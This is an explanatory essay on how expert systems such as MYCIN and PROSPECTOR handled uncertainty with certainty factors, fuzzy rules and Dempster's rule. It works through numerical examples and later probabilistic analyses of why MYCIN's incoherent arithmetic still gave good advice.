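# When incoherent handling of uncertainty still yields good decisions, and when it fails

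## Coherent probability and the schemes that depart from it

A degree of belief is a number for how strongly a person believes a statement, or how strongly the evidence in a computer program supports it. A set of these numbers is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability, so that a single probability distribution could produce them all. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems (programs that give a specialist's advice by applying rules that specialists supplied) often invented their own arithmetic for uncertainty instead of using probability theory. Some of their programs still advised about as well as specialists. Researchers have argued about the reason ever since, and the question matters again for language models, which can attach a confidence to every answer without any guarantee that the numbers are coherent.

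### What coherence requires, and what it leaves out

Suppose a physician knows that exactly one of several bacteria is causing an infection. She gives a probability of 0.5 to *Pseudomonas*, 0.4 to *E. coli*, and 0.7 to "one or the other of those two". Each number looks reasonable alone, but the three are incoherent together. Only one bacterium can be the cause, so the third number must be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

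The axioms behind that check are short. No probability is below 0, a statement that is certain to be true has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up. Conditional probability comes in by definition: the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e, written P(h|e), equals P(h and e) divided by P(e). Bayes' theorem follows in one line:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

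Once a physician has settled how common a disease is, how common a symptom is, and how often the disease produces the symptom, she cannot freely choose how likely the disease is given the symptom.

Coherence depends only on how probabilities relate to one another, whereas three qualities that people easily confuse with it also depend on what happens in the world. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank true cases above false ones. Accuracy is how close the probabilities come to the truth, counted as 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two, where lower is better.

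Three invented forecasters show that a forecaster can have some of these qualities and lack others. They work in a town where it rains on 30% of days, and each gives one number for "rain" and another for "dry".

| Forecaster | On wet days (rain, dry) | On dry days (rain, dry) | Coherent | Calibrated | Ranks wet days above dry days | Brier score for "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | yes | yes | no | 0.210 |
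| Ben | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | yes | no | yes | 0.451 |
| Cara | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 | no | no | yes | 0.055 |

Cara's two numbers add up to 1.2 on wet days and 0.8 on dry ones, so no probability distribution fits them. Her rain forecasts are still by far the most accurate of the three, and someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should use them. Ben's forecasts are coherent, but people who followed them would carry umbrellas all year. Incoherence is a defect, but it doesn't determine how good a forecaster's advice is.

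### MYCIN and its certainty factors

The best-known incoherent reasoner is MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, the program kept its medical knowledge in separate if-then rules, 200 in the original version and almost 500 by 1978. A typical rule applies to an organism whose identity is not yet certain. If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow in air, the rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could bear on identity and tried to establish their premises by applying further rules or asking the physician.

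The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how far evidence raises or lowers belief in a hypothesis. MYCIN's designers built it from two quantities, for which van der Gaag, in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, gives formal definitions. Leaving aside the special cases where the hypothesis is already certain or already excluded, they are:

- Measure of belief: MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if the evidence raises the probability of h, and 0 otherwise.
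- Measure of disbelief: MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h) if the evidence lowers it, and 0 otherwise.
- Certainty factor: CF = MB − MD.

MB is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. If a finding raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, it removes 0.4 of the 0.8 doubt, so MB and the certainty factor are both 0.5. If a finding instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, MD is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and the certainty factor is -0.75.

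A certainty factor therefore measures a change in belief, but it is easily mistaken for the resulting level of belief. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams's 1976 analysis of the model, shows how this mistake can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so a program that ranks by certainty factor puts the less probable hypothesis first. When evidence supports a hypothesis that started with a small probability, the certainty factor is close to the final probability. MYCIN's builders relied on this, as they explain in the retrospective chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, because with many candidate organisms each one starts out improbable. They also concede that the program used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where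 one of the two answers must start at 0.5 or higher.

In practice, most of these numbers were experts' judgments, which bunched around 0.8 and 0.2, rather than values computed from probabilities. A few came from published disease statistics.

MYCIN's inference scheme was a set of rules for combining these numbers and passing them on. When a premise joins several conditions with "and", its strength is the smallest of their certainty factors, and when it joins them with "or", the largest. Along a chain of rules, the program multiplies each rule's certainty factor by the strength of its premise, so doubt about the premise weakens the conclusion. A premise with a zero or negative factor contributes nothing. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates this with a rule that concludes "heart attack" at 0.9 from chest pain and shortness of breath. If a grimace supports chest pain to 0.7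 and a hand at the throat supports shortness of breath to 0.9, the premise gets the smaller value, 0.7, and the conclusion gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

so the second rule removes its share of whatever doubt the first one left. The order makes no difference. How an expert writes the knowledge down does make a difference, though. Suppose any of three findings A, B or C supports D with a strength of 0.5, and all three are present. One rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D" yields 0.5. Three separate rules, which logically come to the same thing, yield 0.875. MYCIN's rule format pushed authors towards separate rules, and the builders knew about the discrepancy. They left it alone because, they write, a clear need to fix it never arose.

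### The 0.2 cut-off

EMYCIN, the general-purpose system that remained when the team took the medical rules out of MYCIN, also applies a cut-off. It treats a condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as false, and the whole "and" premise fails with it (*EMYCIN Antecedent CF* sets out the procedure). MYCIN's builders added the cut-off to prune the search. Without it, a trace of evidence for a rule's first condition would have led the program to investigate the remaining conditions, asking the physician more questions for very little gain. A chain of three rules with strengths 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, for instance, can give its conclusion a certainty factor of at most 0.196, so the conclusion could never count as true.

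The builders describe the cut-off as a practical matter outside the theory. It still put an abrupt step in a smooth scale, and the team argued about this by email in 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, used many small factors, such as 0.05 and 0.1, and relied on them adding up. Under the combining formula, two rules of 0.1 give 0.19 and leave the hypothesis "not known", while a third raises it to 0.27 and triggers other rules. With factors of 0.05, it takes five rules to do this. Bill Clancey objected that nobody had any intuition for the difference between 0.05 and 0.1 in this region, although the program's behaviour depended on it. He reported that above 0.2, even large changes to the factors hardly affected which rules succeeded.

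### A consultation by hand, and the revision of 1977

A small invented case puts the pieces together. The hypothesis is that *Pseudomonas* is causing an infection.

The first rule has a strength of 0.8 and two conditions, to which the program assigns values of 0.5 and 0.9. The premise gets the smaller value, so the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A second rule has a strength of 0.6 and a premise that the laboratory has confirmed, so it contributes the full 0.6. The combined value is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76.

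Now a third rule fires against the hypothesis, with a factor of -0.6. The original MYCIN pooled all favourable evidence into MB and all unfavourable evidence into MD, then subtracted MD from MB, which gives 0.76 − 0.6 = 0.16. This is positive but below the threshold of 0.2, so one adverse finding makes every later rule that depends on *Pseudomonas* fail, despite two favourable findings, one of them just as strong.

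The problem gets worse as evidence accumulates. MYCIN's builders describe eight or nine rules, each with a factor between 0.4 and 0.8, that together raise the measure of belief (MB) to about 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 then reduces the result to 0.199, just under the cut-off. Because MB can never exceed 1, a ninth favourable rule adds almost nothing, but the first unfavourable rule still subtracts its full weight. The builders found this counterintuitive, and it occasionally led MYCIN to wrong inferences.

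Bill van Melle, a member of the project, redefined the combining rule, and from about 1977 all EMYCIN systems used the new version. Factors of the same sign combine as before. For factors of opposite sign the rule became

(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

In the consultation above, this gives 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4, and *Pseudomonas* remains under consideration. A follow-up rule with a strength of 0.8 would now yield 0.32, whereas it would not have fired under the old arithmetic. In the builders' example, 0.999 against 0.8 now gives about 0.99. Evenly matched evidence still nearly cancels, as when 0.55 against 0.5 gives 0.1.

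The revision also saved memory, because the program could store one running number per hypothesis instead of separate MB and MD values. The order of the findings still does not affect the result. If the adverse finding arrives between the two favourable ones, the running value goes from 0.4 to -0.33 and then back to 0.4.

In this episode, the choice of arithmetic mattered. The builders changed one formula because they had seen wrong inferences, and the change moved hypotheses across the cut-off.

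### PROSPECTOR, fuzzy rules and Dempster's rule

PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration system from the research institute SRI, stayed much closer to probability. Its method comes from *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976). The method uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. Each rule has two numbers, which *Using Degree of Sufficiency and Necessity (PROSPECTOR)* labels LS and LN. The program multiplies the odds by LS to raise them when the evidence is present, and by LN to lower them when it is absent. If a mineral deposit has a prior probability of 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. Evidence with an LS of 18 raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If the evidence is absent and LN is 0.3, the odds fall to 1 to 30, a probability of 0.03. With several pieces of evidence, the program multiplies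 the factors together, which is valid only under assumptions about the independence of the evidence.

The experts' estimates can still be incoherent. The numbers just given imply that the evidence has a probability of about 0.107, the only value that makes the weighted average of 0.67 and 0.03 equal the prior of 0.1. A geologist who separately estimates that probability at 30% has contradicted himself, probably without noticing. Duda and his colleagues treated such inconsistency as normal in subjective estimates and as something the method had to handle.

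Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh founded, deals with vague words rather than uncertain facts. A man of 84 inches belongs fully to the set of tall men, a man of 48 inches not at all, and men in between belong to some degree. A man's degree of membership in "tall and strong" is the smaller of his memberships in "tall" and "strong", and his membership in "tall or strong" is the larger. These rules don't violate the laws of probability when they describe vagueness, because degrees of membership aren't probabilities. They can violate those laws when a program applies them to uncertain facts. If the program assigns 0.5 to "the patient has meningitis", it also assigns 0.5 to the negation, and the minimum rule then gives 0.5 to the patient both having and not having meningitis, which has probability 0.

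The rule does less harm when the two facts can be true together. *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 2013), which dates from the mid-1980s, compares the rule with the range that probability theory allows. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.5, the probability of "A and B" can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how A and B are related, and is 0.3 if they are independent. The minimum rule always returns the top of that range. The probability of "A or B" can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and the maximum rule always returns the bottom of that range.

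Dempster's rule is named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, whose theory Glenn Shafer extended in 1976. The theory's main idea is that when evidence partly supports a hypothesis, the remaining belief need not count against it. In the simplest case, a finding commits a share s of belief to the hypothesis and leaves 1 − s uncommitted. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, show that two findings that support the same hypothesis then combine exactly as in MYCIN, so 0.4 and 0.7 give 0.82 under either scheme.

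Dempster's rule and MYCIN's revised rule treat conflicting findings differently. Suppose one finding supports the hypothesis to degree 0.4 and another opposes it to degree 0.8. Multiplying the shares gives 0.08 for the hypothesis, 0.48 against it, 0.12 uncommitted, and 0.32 on the contradiction that it is both true and false. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory share and divides the rest by 0.68, which leaves 0.118 for, 0.706 against and 0.176 uncommitted. MYCIN's revised rule reduces the same evidence to a single number, -0.667. When the two sides are equally strong, MYCIN returns 0, as if there were no evidence, whereas Dempster's rule keeps some belief on both sides. Gordon and Shortliffe thought the second behaviour more realistic, but they had not yet built it into MYCIN.

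Applied to the *Pseudomonas* consultation, the schemes differ only once the evidence conflicts:

| Evidence so far | MYCIN, original | MYCIN, revised | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 for, 0 against |
| 0.4 and 0.6 for | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 for, 0 against |
| 0.4 and 0.6 for, 0.6 against | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 for, 0.26 against |

### Why builders avoided full probability

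All of these people knew Bayes' theorem. MYCIN's team began with it, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to relate their numbers to it. The size of the job put builders off. A complete probability distribution over m yes-or-no statements requires 2^m − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten statements and more than a billion for thirty. In 1975 MYCIN had 65 clinical parameters. If each had been a yes-or-no question, the full distribution would have needed about 37 billion billion numbers, and the program would have had to update them with each new fact.

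The usual workaround was simple Bayes, which applies Bayes' theorem on the assumption that all findings are conditionally independent given each hypothesis. This means that once the true disease is known, one symptom gives no information about another. For ten exclusive diseases and twenty yes-or-no findings, the assumption reduces the number of probabilities needed from more than ten million to 209. But symptoms are often correlated among patients with the same disease. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, reports that most researchers in medical artificial intelligence saw a choice between an impossible number of parameters and "absurd" independence assumptions, though Charniak defended the Bayesian approach. Adams adds that even with independence, a realistic application needed more estimates than anyone could manage, and hospitals lacked the data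 to supply them.

The remaining option was to ask the experts. Physicians were not used to thinking in ratios of probabilities, and Adams thought they would find it easier to say whether a finding counted for or against a hypothesis and then rate its strength on a scale. A certainty factor requires one such rating per rule. In an internal memo in January 1976, Shortliffe outlined five alternative models and recommended careful consideration of one that also used prior probabilities. The team never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred a calculus that needed one number per rule to a sounder one that would have needed two or more.

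### The dispute

That last reason was, in effect, an empirical claim that the arithmetic was good enough because the decisions were good. Many researchers seem to have shared it. Wise and Henrion describe a common perception that results are insensitive to the method of quantifying uncertainty, and add that they could find no experimental tests of it. When Suppes asked MYCIN's builders whether they were modelling how physicians think or how physicians ought to think, they answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that performed well and that doctors could understand.

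The opposing camp started from theory. Someone who bets on incoherent beliefs can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and Wise and Henrion inferred that a program which departs from probability must make worse decisions in some cases. Heckerman, more bluntly, judged the certainty-factor model no more useful than simple Bayes, which it was meant to improve on.

Adams took a position between the two that has held up well. He accepted that MYCIN succeeded "in spite of theoretical objections" and attributed this to its short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses, which kept the faults from building up much. He expected the same model to do worse in many other fields. If he was right, MYCIN's record is good evidence that its kind of task tolerates these faults, but rather weak evidence that the arithmetic is sound. The theoretical case was also incomplete, because showing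 that incoherence must do some harm does not establish how much or how often.

Wise and Henrion reasoned that two representations of uncertainty are equivalent for practical purposes if they lead to the same decision. They could not compare decisions directly, because the non-probabilistic schemes had no agreed method for turning their numbers into decisions. Instead they converted MYCIN's numbers and the fuzzy ones into probabilities, and compared these with the probabilities that follow from the same inputs under the weakest possible extra assumptions. How much a distorted number harms a decision depends on how the program uses it. The three main uses are picking the option with the highest number, acting whenever a number crosses a threshold, and multiplying the numbers by the losses at stake to find the act with the smallest expected loss.

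Suppose the correct probabilities for three organisms are 0.5 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.2 for Z, and an incoherent scheme returns 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1.

- **Picking the top option.** X comes first on both lists. The distortion does no harm.
- **Crossing a threshold.** If the policy is to treat every organism above 0.15, the correct numbers call for treating all three. The scheme leaves out Z.
- **Weighing expected losses.** One drug treats X and Y, another treats Y and Z. An untreated X costs 30 units of harm and an untreated Z costs 100. With the correct numbers the first drug has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the second 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the second is better. With the scheme's numbers the losses come to 10 and 24, and the physician picks the wrong drug, at an extra expected loss of 5.

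The damage in the last case depends on the stakes as well as the numbers. If leaving Z untreated carried a loss of 300, the scheme would give 30 against 24 and lead to the right drug.

MYCIN mostly used certainty factors to rank organisms and decide where to cut off the list. It listed the leading organisms, ended the list at the largest gap between their certainty factors, and looked for drugs to cover those that remained. It did not need to name a single best diagnosis, and its builders admit that they would have had reason to doubt its choice if it had. It also did not weigh losses explicitly. *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so the experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in the rules to make sure that treatment would take it into account. Critics complained that this left the losses "buried" in the certainty factors. Treating such a factor as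 a degree of belief and multiplying it by the harm of a missed infection would therefore count some of that harm twice.

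## What certainty factors assume about the evidence

MYCIN's builders presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. Adams showed in 1976 that much of the arithmetic follows from probability theory if the findings are independent of one another in certain ways. Later analyses worked out which independence conditions are needed and whether a realistic set of findings can meet them.

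### Deriving the combining rule

The derivation starts from the share of doubt that a finding leaves in place. If a finding e favours a hypothesis h, the definition of the measure of belief (MB) gives

1 − MB = P(not h|e) / P(not h)

By Bayes' theorem, the right-hand side equals P(e|not h) / P(e). This ratio compares how common the finding is among patients without the disease with how common it is among all patients. Now take two favourable findings that are independent among all patients and also among patients without the disease. The top and the bottom of the ratio both split into products, so

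1 − MB(both) = (1 − MB₁) × (1 − MB₂)

This is a rearrangement of MYCIN's rule for findings that agree. The same argument applies to two unfavourable findings if they are independent both among all patients and among patients with the disease.

It is strange to assume that two symptoms of the same disease are independent among all patients. The disease produces both, so they occur together more often than they would by chance. Simple Bayes does not need this assumption, and Adams notes that most people in the field assumed independence only within each disease group.

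The assumption also restricts the numbers that an expert may assign. If two findings are independent among all patients and among patients with the disease, then

P(h|e₁ and e₂) = P(h|e₁) × P(h|e₂) / P(h)

and the left-hand side cannot exceed 1. In Adams's example, the disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and the first finding has a measure of belief of 0.7, which takes the probability to 8/11. The second finding, taken alone, may then raise the probability to 1/8 at most. That caps its measure of belief at 0.0375 (Adams gives 0.035). An expert who writes one strong rule for a rare disease has used up nearly all the room for a second. If the first finding proves the disease, the second must be worthless. MYCIN's designers did not mention any such limit, as Adams points out, and their experts wrote factors one rule at a time.

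Adams's cap follows from independence among patients with the disease, whereas the rule for favourable findings requires independence among patients without it. Van der Gaag later separated the two cases. Covering both favourable and unfavourable findings with one set of assumptions requires independence among all patients, among those with the disease and among those without it. Van der Gaag points out that at least one of the two findings must then be irrelevant to h, unless h was already certain or excluded. Under these stricter assumptions, the cap in Adams's example falls from 0.0375 to 0.

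### When the ranking goes wrong

Besides combining certainty factors, MYCIN used them to rank hypotheses, which can put a less probable hypothesis first. In Adams's example, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The second ranks higher because the certainty factor measures the fraction of doubt removed, although the ranking should depend on how much doubt remains.

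Equal priors remove the problem completely. Every hypothesis then starts with the same doubt, so the one with the least doubt left has both the highest factor and the highest probability. Small priors nearly remove it, because a positive factor falls short of the final probability by no more than the prior:

P(h|e) − CF = P(h) × (1 − P(h|e)) / (1 − P(h)) ≤ P(h)

If no organism on the list starts with a probability above 0.08, certainty factors can rank two organisms in the wrong order only when their final probabilities are within 0.08 of each other. For example, an organism that rises from 0.01 to 0.50 gets a factor of 0.495, while one that rises from 0.08 to 0.52 gets 0.478. The less probable organism ranks higher, but few physicians would act on a difference of 0.02. This limit on ranking errors does not apply to yes-or-no questions.

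### Heckerman's repair

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1986 paper (Heckerman, 2013), exposed a more basic fault in the original definition with a short calculation. In the example, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.4, one finding supports it with a factor of 0.7, and another opposes it with a factor of -0.5.

- If the favourable finding comes first, it removes 0.7 of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82. The unfavourable finding then halves this to 0.41.
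- If the unfavourable finding comes first, it halves the probability to 0.2. The favourable finding then removes 0.7 of the remaining doubt, which gives 0.76.

Under the definition of a certainty factor, the combined factor depends on which finding the physician reports first, but MYCIN's combining rule gives the same factor in either order. The definition and the rule contradict each other if each factor keeps its value regardless of the other evidence, as MYCIN's rules assume. Order matters under the definition because it measures favourable evidence relative to the probability's distance from 1 and unfavourable evidence relative to its distance from 0.

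Heckerman dropped the designers' definition of certainty factors but kept the properties they had wanted. The order of the evidence must not matter, a factor of 0 must leave belief unchanged, equal and opposite factors must cancel, a stronger update must stay stronger after further evidence, and 1 and -1 must stand for proof and disproof. He proved that, if the findings are conditionally independent, any smooth function of the prior and final probabilities with these properties must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, λ = P(e|h) / P(e|not h). The likelihood ratio works because, in the odds form of Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds of h by λ. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and λ and 1/λ cancel.

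Infinitely many such functions exist. One of them reproduces MYCIN's arithmetic exactly:

- CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is 1 or more
- CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1

In the earlier *Pseudomonas* consultation, the certainty factors 0.4, 0.6 and -0.6 correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.67, 2.5 and 0.4. The product of these ratios is 1.67, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.4, the same value the revised rule of 1977 gave. Van Melle's practical fix therefore has an exact interpretation in terms of probability.

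Grosof's *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) shows that the revised rule is also equivalent to a special case of Dempster-Shafer theory, although the two schemes had seemed to handle conflicting evidence differently. In the earlier example, with 0.4 for a hypothesis and 0.8 against it, Dempster's rule (before rescaling) leaves a share of 0.20 compatible with the hypothesis and 0.60 compatible with its negation. The ratio is 1/3, which converts to MYCIN's -0.667.

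The repair changes what the numbers mean. A factor of 0.8 now means a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a prior of 0.1 to odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of 0.36. Under the original definition, the same factor raises it to 0.82. Heckerman reports that MYCIN's experts gave their factors with something like the final probability P(h|e) in mind, which for an improbable organism is close to the original definition. The arithmetic is therefore sound for the redefined factor, which nobody had asked the experts to estimate.

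Under the new reading, small priors also no longer ensure a correct ranking. An organism with a prior of 0.01 and a factor of 0.95 ends at 0.17, while one with a prior of 0.05 and a factor of 0.9 ends at 0.34, so the organism with the higher factor is less probable. Only equal priors still guarantee the right order. Heckerman proposed asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis starts at 0.5 and to say how probable it is after the finding. The likelihood ratio can be calculated directly from the answer.

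### Which steps agree with the original definitions

Van der Gaag instead kept the original definitions and tested each step of the program against them. She assumed that the numbers going into a step are correct and examined when the number coming out is also correct.

| Step | Condition for agreement with probability |
|---|---|
| Two findings for h | Independent among all cases and among cases without h |
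| Two findings against h | Independent among all cases and among cases with h |
| One finding for h and one against | No agreement in general |
| Chain from e through i to h | Every case of h is a case of i, and every case of i shows e |
| "And" and "or" in a premise | No natural set of conditions found |

The condition for chains requires each step to narrow the group of patients under consideration. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a fever, 20 of those 50 have a bacterial infection, 10 of those 20 have *Pseudomonas*, and nobody without a fever has either. Fever raises the probability of bacterial infection from 0.2 to 0.4, which gives a measure of belief of 0.25. Bacterial infection raises the probability of *Pseudomonas* from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives a measure of 0.444. MYCIN multiplies the two and gets 0.111. Calculating directly from fever to *Pseudomonas* gives the same result, since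 fever raises the probability of *Pseudomonas* from 0.1 to 0.2. Adams had thought that MYCIN's chaining rule failed even under these conditions, but van der Gaag proved that it holds.

Chains that do not narrow in this way can go wrong, partly because MYCIN ignores a rule when its premise looks false. In Heckerman's example, a rule gives "does social work" a factor of 0.4 if a person is an extrovert. Suppose we know only that someone likes solo backpacking, which counts against being an extrovert with a factor of -0.5. MYCIN returns 0 for social work. Heckerman's version returns -0.2 if not being an extrovert counts against social work as strongly as being one counts for it. In his later overview of the model, Heckerman is less critical and calls the chaining rule a close approximation to probability under the likelihood-ratio reading.

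The minimum rule for "and" fails in a less obvious way. Van der Gaag considers a suggestion by Wise and Henrion that the rule assumes maximum correlation, so that the less probable condition never holds without the more probable one. That assumption would justify the rule for probabilities, but certainty factors measure changes in probability. Suppose A implies B, and evidence raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of B from 0.5 to 0.6. The measures of belief are 0.44 for A and 0.2 for B. Since "A and B" is equivalent to A, its measure should be 0.44, but the minimum rule returns 0.2.

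Adams doubted that these rules mattered much in practice. Van der Gaag disagreed, because the program applies them whenever a premise has more than one condition. The rules do no harm if the physician or the laboratory has confirmed every condition, because every factor in the premise is then 1.

### Three or more hypotheses

Heckerman's reading requires findings to be independent of one another both among cases where hypothesis h is true and among cases where it is false. Duda and his colleagues made the same two assumptions for PROSPECTOR. These assumptions are strong, but both can hold for a single yes-or-no hypothesis. MYCIN's main task, however, was to identify an organism from a long list.

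In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed that, with three or more exclusive hypotheses that cover all the possibilities, the two assumptions together prevent any finding from changing any probability. The philosopher Clark Glymour found an unusual counterexample, in which one finding ruled out every hypothesis except one. In *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, Johnson (1985) showed that updating is possible, but that at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

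The proof is short. For two findings and n hypotheses, Johnson merges the two assumptions into one equation per hypothesis and adds the equations up. This leaves

(n − 2) × P(e₁ and e₂) = (n − 2) × P(e₁) × P(e₂)

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and nothing follows. With three or more, n − 2 cancels, and the findings must be independent among all cases as well. Putting this back into the equation for a single hypothesis h gives

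[P(e₁) − P(e₁|h)] × [P(e₂) − P(e₂|h)] = 0

One of the brackets must be zero, so one of the findings is exactly as common when h is true as it is overall, and the physician can learn nothing about h from it. Van der Gaag found the same problem when all three kinds of independence hold, but here the third kind follows from the other two.

Johnson gives an example that satisfies every assumption and still allows some updating. Translated into four equally likely organisms and two laboratory tests, the chances of a positive result are:

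| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 positive | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Test 2 positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Test 1 can change only the probabilities of A and B, and test 2 can change only those of C and D, so no organism can gain support from both tests.

The assumption that usually fails is that findings are independent of each other when h is false. Johnson illustrates this with two measuring instruments whose errors are unrelated, such as thermometers. If the physician knows that the patient's temperature is 39°C, one reading doesn't help predict the other. But if the physician knows only that the temperature is *not* 39°C, a reading of 36°C on one thermometer makes a similar reading on the other very likely. Findings are related in the same way when h is false, because "not h" covers all the rival hypotheses and each finding is evidence about which of them is true.

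This result doesn't affect simple Bayes, which only assumes that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. The designers had introduced certainty factors partly to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of simple Bayes, but for a list of organisms, certainty factors require stronger ones. In Heckerman's example of an unknown aircraft, airspeed, fuselage size and heat plume might well be independent given each type of aircraft, but if so, they cannot all be independent given "not this type".

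Johnson's theorem covers only exact independence, not approximate independence. If one rival to a hypothesis h holds nearly all of the remaining probability, "not h" behaves almost like a single hypothesis. Odds-likelihood updating, which multiplies likelihood ratios to update each hypothesis against its negation, could then come close to the right answer even with many hypotheses.

### Why uncertain rules interact

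Builders of expert systems liked rules because they could add or delete one without rewriting the rest. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the late 1980s, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) distinguish two senses of this claim. One is that the program still runs after the change, which is true of almost any rule-based system. The other, much stronger, is that the remaining rules stay correct. Logical rules have this second property. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further fact about the lines can weaken that conclusion. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 may not stay correct, because other evidence can change how strongly the finding supports the conclusion.

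Heckerman and Horvitz's *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* demonstrates this with three jars of jelly beans. The first contains one white bean and one black, the second two white, and the third two black. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back before the next draw.

A black bean on the first draw rules out the second jar but leaves the probability of the first at 1/3, so the rule "if black, then first jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. By symmetry, so should "if white, then first jar". If the first bean is white and the second is black, the jar must be the first, because only it contains both colours, but combining the two rules still gives a factor of 0.

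The draws are independent given each jar, so simple Bayes gets this case exactly right. The rule format can also fit it, but only with rules about sequences. After a black bean, another black one gives the first jar a certainty factor of -0.5, and a white one proves it is the first jar. Each rule then depends on earlier draws, and the number of rules grows with the number of draws.

A different kind of interaction arises when one effect has several possible causes. Mr. Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing, and then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes it more likely that the alarm is ringing but less likely that there was a burglary. A program with the rules "if earthquake, then alarm" and "if alarm, then burglary" would instead increase the certainty of both. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts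 against burglary does not help, because without the neighbour's call, the news should not affect the certainty of a burglary. A correct set of rules needs a rule for almost every combination of observations. If Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

Heckerman also describes the simpler problem of shared sources. After the Chernobyl disaster, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths might all go back to one telephone interview. If the three reports each have a certainty factor of 0.5, the program combines them to get 0.875, as it would for three independent investigations.

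As a remedy, Heckerman and Horvitz propose the belief network, a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another and a table of probabilities for each variable. The alarm's table has four probabilities, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake, and the program uses them to work out the interaction. Changes remain fairly local. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day, he only has to revise the probability of the neighbour's call.

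MYCIN's team knew in 1976 that treating related findings as separate could give wrong answers. In a memo reproduced in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Clancey wrote three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain counts 0.1 for rain, many clouds count another 0.1, and summer counts 0.9 against it. For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the original arithmetic gives -0.71, but Clancey's judgment was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in a season when he expects neither. The revised arithmetic would give -0.88, which is further off, because it fixed a different fault in the formula and still treats the three findings as separate.

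Shortliffe insisted from the start that dependent findings belong together in a single rule. A later diagnostic system for lymph-node disease, described in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013), followed the same principle by merging the size and distribution of dead tissue into one feature with four values. But this approach relies on rule writers noticing every dependence. Shortliffe also held that the factors one finding gives to mutually exclusive hypotheses should add up to no more than 1. He reported that his team's rules often broke this limit, which suggests that rule writers did not always meet such requirements.

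### Adams's conjecture

Despite all this, MYCIN gave good advice. Adams offered its short chains and simple hypotheses as the probable reason, but gave no measurements.

The builders later examined the program's reasoning and reported in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that chains were short and premises often entered a rule at full strength, so multiplying along the chain changed little. Many conclusions also rested on a single rule, which left the program nothing to combine, so the independence assumptions behind the combining rule had no effect. The exceptions were "a few key parameters". These presumably included the identity of the organism, since it was the main diagnostic decision, and Johnson's result applies there.

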